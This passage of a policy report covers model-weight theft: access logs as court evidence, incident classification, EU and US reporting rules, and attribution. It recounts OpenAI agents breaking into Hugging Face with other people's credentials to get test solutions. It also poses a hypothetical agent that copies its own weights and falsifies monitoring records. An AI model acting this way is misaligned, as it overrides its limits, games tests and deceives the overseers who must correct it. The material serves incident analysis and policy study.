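Somebody has read the file one more time than the key was released, and the extra terabyte did not go to an approved server. If the servers had also received 7 TB, one of them could plausibly have repeated a failed load. The copy may still be encrypted because the seventh reader didn't get a key, so the owner has a chance to secure the key before the thief gets it.

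The comparison is less exact once data leaves the company, because a thief may have compressed the file first. Counting key releases and file reads also doesn't help if an intruder takes the weights from an inference server's memory.

The owner also has to assign people to follow up when counts disagree. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) argues that logging can support oversight of an AI system but doesn't by itself satisfy a legal duty to provide that oversight.

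### Chain of custody

Investigators who copy a log need to be able to show what happened to the copy afterwards, so they keep a chain of custody, the documented history of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. For an exported log file, each entry might give the time, who handed over and received the file, where it was stored, and its hash.

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). It treats the chain of custody as a key part of handling evidence, and has an annex on the minimum documentation for passing evidence between parties. Its list of devices includes floppy disks, but it doesn't prescribe particular tools, so investigators can apply it to newer systems. It is also meant to help countries exchange evidence, though each country's own rules still decide what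 its courts will accept.

If the file's hash in court matches its hash at export, nobody has changed the file in between. To show that the log was not altered before the export, the company needs the roots it published earlier. Without them, an opponent can argue that the company altered the log before exporting it.

### What US courts ask of a log

American federal courts consider whether a record is authentic and, separately, whether the rule against hearsay excludes it. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party uses to prove the truth of what it says. An engineer's stated reason for requesting access could fall under this rule. Rule 803(6), in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, makes an exception for business records if they meet these conditions:

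- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at or near the time.
- The organisation kept it as part of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice.
- A custodian or other qualified witness confirms all this, in person or by certificate.
- The opponent doesn't show that the source or method is untrustworthy.

A log that runs every day fits these conditions better than a timeline staff compile after an incident. Rule 803(7) also lets a party use a missing entry to prove that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such things. An owner could use the lack of an approval entry to show that nobody had approved a copy. The defence could reply that the log has gaps, so the owner would want sequence numbers and matching counts to show that the log is complete.

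Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a party show that evidence is authentic with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if a qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. In an example on LexBlog, a party wants to use a computer's record of which USB drives someone connected to it. The certificate has to describe how the operating system records a connection, why the process is accurate, and how the printout reflects what the computer stored.

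Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The qualified person usually certifies that the hash of the copy matches the hash of the original. The certificate must contain everything a witness would need to say, and the other side must receive notice so it can prepare a challenge.

A certificate does not stop a defendant from contesting who put the data on a drive or arguing that a system's output is unreliable, according to the committee notes in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, which introduced both rules. The owner of stolen weights therefore still has to connect an account name to a person. The notes also provide for certificates made in a foreign country, which is useful if the log is on a server abroad.

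The US rules for AI-generated evidence are less settled. Anthropic wants AI systems to search its development records for signs of threats, and a company might one day offer the results of such a search in court. Draft Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced those results. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May 2026 not to recommend the rule yet and revised the draft for further study.

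### Storage, privacy and the log as a target

Hashing log entries takes little time or memory. The software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) processed over 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records. If it could sustain that rate, one machine would process a billion entries in just over two hours. At 500 bytes each, a billion entries a day take up 500 GB. The hash tree adds about 64 GB, because it has roughly two 32-byte hashes for each entry. A year of logs, including the tree, comes to about 206 TB.

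The records an owner needs to replay answers can be much larger. If a provider sends 1 TB of answers a day, and prompts are nine times as long as answers, as on OpenRouter, storing a year of both would take about 3,650 TB.

Investigators benefit from long retention because a stolen model may not appear elsewhere until months after the theft. But prompts can contain medical questions, business plans and other private matters, so customers have good reason to want them deleted. One compromise is to delete prompts and answers after a few weeks and keep the access records longer, subject to any period the law sets. The tree still works after a deletion because a proof needs only the deleted entry's hash, but investigators can no longer read the deleted answer or replay it for inference verification.

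Even a hash can reveal a short entry. A company has a limited number of accounts and checkpoints, so someone who receives an entry's hash as part of a proof could hash likely entries until one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. If the company destroys that number along with the entry, nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses.

A log also helps attackers who can read it. Laurie and colleagues warn that outsiders can search public certificate logs for hard-to-find website names and use them to plan targeted attacks. An access log for model weights would be more useful to attackers, because it lists where each checkpoint is, which accounts can open it and who approves requests. The owner therefore needs to encrypt the log, restrict who can read it, and record each reading in a second log run by different administrators.

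## Classifying an incident and deciding whether it must be reported

A log may show that an account read a weights file at 02:14 and that a terabyte left the network over the following day. Staff must then decide what kind of event this was and whether the company has to report it to an authority. Each reporting law defines reportable events differently, so a company that has recorded only "security incident involving model weights" will struggle to tell whether any of the definitions applies.

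### A ladder of events

A theft of weights can pass through up to six stages. For each stage, the last column of the table gives the closest entry in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

| Stage | What has happened | Where to look for evidence | Closest ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Someone tried to reach the weights and failed | Refused logins and key requests | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), if the password was stolen |
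| Access | Someone without permission opened or read the weights | Storage and key-release logs | Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) |
| Copying | An extra copy exists on the owner's systems | Copying log | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) |
| Transfer out | Some or all of the file has left | Network counts, cloud provider's records | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) |
| Publication | Anyone can download the weights | Public websites, fingerprint tests | None |
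| Use by another party | Somebody else is running the copy | Fingerprint tests, seized machines | External Harms (AML.T0048), if someone suffers harm |

An incident can skip stages. An employee can publish weights directly by uploading the wrong folder to a public site, and a state can run stolen weights in its own data centre without ever publishing them. A record should therefore have a separate entry for each stage, not just the highest one reached.

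It also needs an entry for who acted: an outsider, an insider, a lawful holder of a copy, an AI system, or someone who made a mistake. The entry must allow "unknown", because who acted will often be unclear in the first days.

Each entry then needs a grade for how certain the finding is. Three grades are probably enough if everyone uses them the same way. "Suspected" could mean that one record points to the event and an innocent explanation is still plausible. "Probable" could mean that records kept by different people agree. "Confirmed" could require the copy itself, a credible admission, or records that leave no other reasonable explanation.

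For the company that found one more read of its weights file than key releases, and whose extra terabyte was not sent to any approved server, unauthorised access is probable and copying is suspected, but it is unknown whether the weights were transferred out or who was responsible. Investigators can also be certain of a late stage while knowing little about an earlier one. In the LLaMA leak, publication is confirmed, but public accounts do not identify who passed the files on.

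### Where ATLAS and the OECD framework fit badly

Other defenders can use an ATLAS code to search their own systems for the same method. But the code is a poor label for a whole incident because it doesn't record whether the method worked or how sure the investigators are. ATLAS is also built around adversaries, so it has no natural code for an accidental upload or for a research partner that breaks its contract.

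The catalogue puts distillation in the same broad category as theft of the weights file. Its entry "Extract AI Model" (AML.T0024.002) covers imitating a model by querying it, which it classes as exfiltration through the interface that customers use. An attacker who hijacks a server and hides the weights in its answers also uses that interface, but gets the actual file. An analyst could reasonably classify this second attack as either AML.T0024 or AML.T0025, so two companies attacked in the same way might record it differently.

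In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria meant to make reports from different countries comparable. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of human or intellectual property rights. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

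In most weight thefts, the AI system is stolen but does not cause the theft. The thief violates the owner's intellectual property rights, but not through the system's development, use or malfunction. Theft alone is therefore easier to classify as a hazard, and it would clearly become an incident only if someone used the stolen model to do harm. The definition of an incident fits better when a model copies itself, because the system's behaviour then causes the event.

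The OECD criteria focus on the harm, the people affected and the purpose of the system. An owner could complete a report based on them without identifying the stolen checkpoint, the amount of data taken or its destination, so the owner would have to add those facts.

### The EU's five-day rule

The European Union's rules cover weight theft more directly than any others now in force. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. Under Commitment 9 of the chapter, developers have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death.

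The glossary's definition of exfiltration covers both access to weights in secure storage and their transfer out of it, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The duty to report can therefore begin when the weights are accessed, before any data has left the company. A failed attempt is a "near miss". Developers don't have to report a near miss by itself, but they include relevant ones when they report a serious incident.

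The reporting deadlines probably cover ordinary theft as well as a model copying itself. A company could argue that only self-copying counts, because the deadlines apply when the involvement of the developer's model "led to" the breach, and in an ordinary theft the model does nothing. However, the glossary also covers transfers by an unauthorised actor, and signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its purpose.

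The other dispute could be over the term "serious incident". The EU's AI Act defines it by results such as death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property, and does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the European Commission's glossary, the Act's definitions override the Code's. A company whose weights were stolen without visible consequence might argue that no serious incident had occurred. The regulator could reply that the theft seriously harmed the company's property, and that the Code names exfiltration.

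The Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A provider that does not sign must still report serious incidents under the Act without undue delay, but it has not accepted the Code's five-day limit. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations, and small companies may be exempt from some of the reporting.

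### Injury as a condition in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Any of these four events counts:

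- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a model's weights that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last item excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

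If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after it has caused an injury, so this shorter deadline can't require a warning before the first person is hurt. If a company learned that an armed group had its weights and was planning an attack, the weight-theft provision would not require it to tell anyone.

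New York's final law has the same four triggers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

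Many descriptions of the New York law still use the definition from an earlier text published by the New York State Senate. That definition covered theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or "escape" of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even without an injury. The governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the eventual compromise, California's wording replaced much of the bill.

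New York may widen the reporting duty without a new law. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the new office that will enforce the act may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use that power to ask about thefts that cause no injuries, though a developer might object that the legislature deliberately left them out.

Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the law's weight-theft provision as covering "certain unauthorized access". Illinois based much of its law on the other two states' laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, so "certain" probably refers to the same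 injury condition.

### What investors must learn

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents, whether or not anyone was injured. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to disclose it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a form that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires for important news. The US Attorney General can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

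Anthropic has been subject to the rule since its shares began trading in November 2026. The theft of its best unreleased model would very likely be material, because investors value the company largely for its models, but the theft of an old model it was about to retire might not be. A Form 8-K is public, unlike the reports to the EU and the states, so the thief can read it.

The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unauthorised events on information systems the company owns or uses. A theft from a rented cloud server would qualify, but a leak from a customer's own machines probably would not. Foreign companies listed in the United States have a similar duty to report on Form 6-K, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

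In that letter, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it considerably. They had already petitioned for its removal in May 2025, as freewritings.law's *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC* (2025) reports. The SEC now has a new chair and a majority appointed by Republican presidents, which DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025) gives as one reason to doubt that the rules will last.

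### Two bills in Congress

Federal law had not changed the state rules by early December 2026. Over the previous year, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Two House bills would require reports of stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.

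The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies most of California's four triggers but removes the words about death and injury from the provision on weights. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. But the bill also has no severity test for unauthorised access, so a developer might have to file a federal report if an engineer opened a checkpoint an hour after their permission expired.

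The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report an incident and would also cover some failed attempts. Developers would have to report an attempted theft if they reasonably judged that it had a credible prospect of success, as well as signs that a model was trying to exfiltrate weights by itself outside a testing environment. A further provision would cover near misses that posed a serious risk, where only luck or some other outside circumstance prevented harm. It would not cover attacks that the company's own safeguards stopped.

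The bills also define weights differently. In the FRONTIER Act, as in California, a model weight is any single trained number in the model. In the AI Incident Reporting Act, weights count only if they are enough to substantially reproduce the model or let someone use it. If a defender stopped a theft after 30% of the file had been transferred, the FRONTIER Act would clearly treat that as exfiltration. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the company might have to report it as an attempted theft.

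The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Broadband Breakfast reported that on 19 November Lori Trahan, the Act's co-sponsor, called for a different rule, under which more protective state laws would remain in force and weaker ones would be overridden. State laws that require weight theft to be reported only if it causes an injury would be among the weaker ones.

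Neither bill is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package of AI bills could reach a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

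### Four invented incidents

Suppose that a large American developer, listed on a US exchange and signed up to the EU Code, faces these four events:

- Failed intrusion: an outsider logs in with a stolen password and requests a decryption key. The key system refuses, and the outsider never opens the weights.
- Silent theft: a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model. Nobody is hurt, and the model does not appear anywhere.
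- Onward transfer: a research partner in New York, which lawfully holds a copy on its own machines, breaks its contract and gives the weights to a company abroad.
- Self-copying: an AI agent copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company and falsifies the monitoring records to hide the transfer.

The table applies each set of rules to these events, treating New York's law as already in force.

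| Rules | Failed intrusion | Silent theft | Onward transfer | Self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No (near miss) | Yes, 5 days | Probably, 5 days | Yes, 5 days |
| California | No | No | No | Yes if the deception shows greater catastrophic risk, 15 days |
| New York | No | No | No | Same test as California, 72 hours |
| Form 8-K | Unlikely to be material | Yes if material, 4 business days | Probably not | Yes if material, 4 business days |
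| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Yes, 72 hours | Probably, 72 hours | Yes, 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Only if it had a credible prospect of success, 7 days | Yes, 7 days | Probably, 7 days | Yes, 7 days |

The rules differ most on the silent theft. The EU would hear about it within days, but these laws would not require a report to California or New York. None of the American rules in the table that are now in force would require a privately held developer to tell anyone. In April, Senators Grassley and Banks asked whether a developer would notify the government of a suspected theft by a foreign actor. For a privately held developer, the answer would depend largely on its own policy.

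The onward transfer is probably reportable because the research partner had permission to hold the weights but not to pass them on. The company abroad is easier to describe as an unauthorised actor. A regulator would have to argue that the weights left "secure storage" at the partner, even though the developer's own storage was never breached. Export law, which has its own procedures, may also apply.

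In the self-copying case, California and New York would require a report because of the agent's deception. If the agent had copied itself openly, using permissions that an engineer had carelessly given it, the deception trigger would not apply. The developer might still have to report the event as harm from a catastrophic risk, since the agent had evaded its developer's control, but only if the loss of property exceeded $1 billion. Both states count intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that a secret model worth several billion dollars had lost most of its value, even though the developer would still have the original. New York does not count falls in the value of a company's shares.

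### When the clock starts

A 72-hour deadline can fall after a 15-day one if a later event starts it. Suppose a security team gets an alarm about unusual traffic on Monday 1 March 2027. By Thursday 4 March, it has matched the traffic to reads of a weights file and thinks theft is likely. Investigators confirm on Wednesday 10 March that a copy has left the company's systems, and on Friday 12 March the company decides that the loss is material. On 1 September, police tell the company that somebody has used the stolen model in an attack that injured people.

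| Rules | What starts the clock | Start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Reasonable belief | 4 March | 7 March |
| EU Code | Awareness that the model is involved | 4 March | 9 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Reasonable belief | 4 March | 11 March |
| Form 8-K | Finding that the loss is material | 12 March | 18 March |
| New York | Facts showing that the theft caused an injury | 1 September | 4 September |
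| California | Discovery that the theft caused an injury | 1 September | 16 September |

The EU would get its report more than six months before California. Most of that gap comes from the injury condition, and California's longer deadline accounts for only 10 days.

The starting point can also be disputed when different teams in a company know different things. At OpenAI, one team saw some of its agents' forbidden internet access in late May 2026, but the alert that exposed the agents did not come until 19 July. If the incident had involved weights, OpenAI and a regulator might have disagreed by seven weeks about when the company became aware of it.

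New York's test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by declining to draw a conclusion. The 72 hours can start when the company learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whatever its staff call the event. However, the law also allows the period to start from a "determination" that one has occurred. Because the two starting points are joined by "or", a developer might claim that it can use the later one. The regulator would presumably insist on the earlier, since otherwise the reasonable-belief wording would have no effect. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument.

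A company can reduce these disputes by dating each change of grade in its record. If the entry for transfer out moved from "suspected" to "probable" on 4 March, staff know when to start counting towards the EU reporting deadline, and a regulator can later compare that date with the log.

### Should a report wait for an injury?

The best reason for an injury condition is that it excludes trivial events. Without a severity test, an agency could receive a report each time an employee opened the wrong file, and might miss the serious cases among them. Reports of security weaknesses are also sensitive, and an agency that collects them becomes a target for hackers. A state emergency office may have little help to offer a company after a foreign intelligence service has stolen its model weights.

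Using the same definition in several states saves companies work too. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But states could also agree on a definition without the injury condition.

The main objection to the condition is that a report is most useful before anyone has been hurt, because stolen weights can't be recovered with any confidence. With an early report, other developers could look for the same intruder, and the government could try to stop the copy from spreading. AGORA's text of the California law includes a finding that public authorities should be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", which a report made only after an injury does little to achieve.

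The condition also depends on evidence the owner may never have. To show that a theft resulted in an injury, somebody has to establish that the attacker used an AI model, that the model came from the stolen copy, and that it contributed to the harm. If the owner never discovers that connection, a theft could lead to deaths abroad without ever triggering the duty to report.

The worry about too many reports is convincing for attempts and minor access violations, but much less so for completed thefts. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models up to 2024, and an agency could handle the reports even if the true number is many times higher. Lawmakers can also exclude trivial cases in other ways, such as the EU's requirement that a breach be serious, or the test of increased risk that New York abandoned.

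A better trigger would be probable copying of a frontier model's weights by someone without permission, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Attempts could be reportable only when they had a credible prospect of success, as in the AI Incident Reporting Act. This test would exclude an engineer whose permission had expired and still give the authorities a chance to act before the stolen model did damage.

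## Tracing an act to a person, a company or a state

A company can report a theft of model weights without knowing who did it, but prosecutors and governments have to identify a culprit before they can bring charges or impose sanctions. To do that, investigators have to establish which machine took part, which account or person controlled it, which organisation that person worked for, and whether a sponsor such as a government was behind the organisation. Each question needs different evidence, and investigators may answer one firmly and still know little about the next.

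### From a machine to a sponsor

Suppose an owner finds that a terabyte of its weights went to a server in the Netherlands. The network address identifies the machine. The hosting company's records show that a customer calling himself J. Smith rented it, but not who he is. Police later identify him as an engineer at a foreign AI company, but they don't know whether his managers ordered the theft or he acted on his own to impress them. If the managers did order it, police would still need to establish whether a government ministry had asked them to.

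| Question | Evidence that can help | What can mislead investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Network addresses, copying logs, hosting records | Hijacked or rented servers |
| Which account or person? | Logins, payments, reused nicknames, interviews | Stolen passwords, false names |
| Which organisation? | Tools, targets, working hours, employment records | Shared tools, planted clues |
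| Which sponsor? | Intercepted orders, money transfers, informants | Guesses based on nationality or motive |

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a matter of degree, in which investigators reduce uncertainty at three levels. At the technical level, analysts work out how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they combine that evidence with other information and test competing explanations of what kind of attack it was. At the strategic level, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from the technical level to the strategic, because a file can show how an intruder got in but seldom why.

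The work doesn't always follow that order. An informant or a political crisis may point to a suspect before anyone has found a suspicious file, and new technical details can overturn a theory about the sponsor. The analysts Rid and Buchanan interviewed were all sceptical of fixed checklists.

Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies, came to light in 1998. Investigators attributed it to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. They began with data from the affected computers, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. An AI company has no satellites or informants, so it may be able to identify the machine and the account used in a theft but will rarely be able to prove who sponsored it.

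Private investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion further when the intruder has been careless. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping through registration data. Photographs in Chen's online album then led the researcher to a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan found this evidence convincing, though they note that two other leading security companies were more sceptical of research into individuals.

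### Likelihood and confidence

Investigators who can't be certain should say how uncertain they are. Rid and Buchanan recommend the words intelligence analysts use to express estimates, such as "likely". US intelligence agencies' writing standards define "likely" as a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%.

The agencies state their confidence in a judgement separately from how likely they think it is to be true. High confidence generally means good information from several sources supports the judgement. Moderate confidence generally means the information is credible but not well corroborated, and low confidence means it is thin or fragmentary. An agency might therefore judge it likely that a government ordered a theft but have such low confidence in that judgement that one new document could change it.

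An answer about the sponsor often depends on three earlier answers. Suppose investigators are 95% sure of the machine. If they have the right machine, they are 90% sure of the person. If they have the right person, they are 80% sure of the organisation, and if that is right too, they are 70% sure of the sponsor. The chance that the whole chain is correct is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48

A chain of four fairly strong steps is slightly more likely than not to contain an error. Investigators can rarely put numbers on their doubts, and Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical precision in this field can conceal a lack of insight. Evidence from outside the chain can also help. For example, an intercepted order from a minister could identify the sponsor even if nobody found the server.

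The grades "suspected", "probable" and "confirmed" also work here, as long as the incident record grades each of the four answers separately. With a single grade for "attribution", readers could mistake confirmation of the server used for evidence that a suspected government was involved.

### Rented servers, shared tools and false flags

An intruder can use their own server, rent one or hijack somebody else's. The intruder's own server may reveal a physical location. If the server is rented, the hosting company may hand over registration details and logs. A hijacked server belongs to another victim, whose address appears in the records instead of the intruder's.

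Attackers hijack other people's devices so often that the machine used in a theft is a poor guide to who committed it. In April 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were working through networks of hijacked home and small-office devices. One such network, Raptor Train, had infected more than 200,000 devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). A company that traced its stolen weights to one of those devices might find a household router whose owner knew nothing about the theft.

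Stolen passwords cause the same trouble with accounts, because the name in the log may belong to an employee who had no part in the act. In a case against a person, such as the one against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, a court needs more than an account name. Investigators often connect an account to a person because somebody makes a mistake. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username that he also used in a post asking for technical help, and that post gave an email address containing his real name.

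Shared software can link two attacks if few people have access to it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and a later spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available. Common tools are much weaker evidence. The security company FireEye described "digital quartermasters" that supply the same software to several groups, so even an unusual tool may identify only the supplier. An attack run by an AI agent is also hard to trace this way, since thousands of unconnected customers may be using the same model.

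An attacker can easily fake language and working hours to make somebody else look guilty, which is called planting a false flag. In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers, US prosecutors noted that the intruders' servers stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto and thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use it. Both clues would be weaker evidence today, because an AI agent can write idiomatic Spanish and work whatever hours its operator chooses.

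Investigators can also mislead themselves. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and then assume, without evidence of any order, that Iran directed them. An American company that finds its weights on a server in China could make the same mistake by assuming that the Chinese government was behind the theft. The server's location is very little evidence of that.

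Comparing records that different people control helps investigators trace a theft, as it does with logs. A thief can easily plant a Spanish word in a program, but would find it much harder to also falsify a hosting company's payment records and a suspect's travel history.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how two sets of records can identify an organisation. Hugging Face knew a great deal about what had happened but did not know for certain who had done it. Nobody has reported a theft of weights, but an owner of stolen weights could face the same problem.

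The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it with a language model that sorts through security data for signals that may be connected. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". It says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, but it does not name a culprit.

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys, which the company said took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines, so none of the evidence had to leave the company.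 *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical timeline that put the total at about 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters.

Hugging Face could not identify the responsible company even from this detailed log. It noticed that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a framework for security research, which turned out to be a good clue, but it did not know which language model the software was running. The agents had worked through other people's accounts and public websites. According to OpenAI, they used credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and used one of those accounts as a relay and staging area. Hugging Face would have accused a bystander if it had named that account's owner as the attacker.

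OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI received the alert that exposed its agents, though it did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

The two investigations were linked on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI staff had preserved files from an account that its agents had been using to store material on another company's service. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

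OpenAI concluded from this match only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. Two unrelated intruders could have obtained the same credentials. But Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the storage account and the network name of an internal OpenAI server, and the combination is very hard to explain by coincidence.

The server's name would have been weaker evidence by itself. An attacker could have planted it to incriminate OpenAI, or broken into OpenAI and launched the attack from there. OpenAI's records of what its agents had done ruled out those explanations. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

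The FBI knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement by 16 July, and sources told Reuters that the company had called the FBI before hearing from OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The article gives no indication that the FBI knew whose AI agents were involved. Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

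The agents had no human operator directing each step, so OpenAI could identify the models involved but not an individual intruder. Nobody has alleged an outside sponsor. OpenAI says the models were trying to obtain the solutions to their test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

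### What others found afterwards

OpenAI had correctly traced earlier suspicious activity inside its own network but misjudged its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June, staff followed an alert to agents taking part in the same kind of test, but decided that the test didn't need to stop.

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour. Their 91-page review covered only 7–13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period includes the break-in but not the activity in May and June.

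In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two accounts at Hugging Face as early as 13 May and sent unusual files to its servers. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event in its technical report, which described an agent using an exposed credential that day to look for a file. The researchers thought the probing went further than that. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July intrusion. The Reuters account appears in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026).

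Two outside experts agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. One, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, said the behaviour matched theirs "to a tee". Matching behaviour is less conclusive than matching credentials, since another developer's agents might act similarly. But two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that an outside AI safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages, before OpenAI staff knew about it.

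These discoveries support Rid and Buchanan's argument that publishing evidence improves attribution. Once OpenAI had described how its agents behaved, others could look for the same behaviour elsewhere. An investigation that ends with the company's report may identify the right culprit but miss some of its actions.

### Distillation through false accounts

In a distillation case, investigators have no stolen file to trace, only customer accounts. They can see every question a customer asked but may find it very hard to identify who is behind the account.

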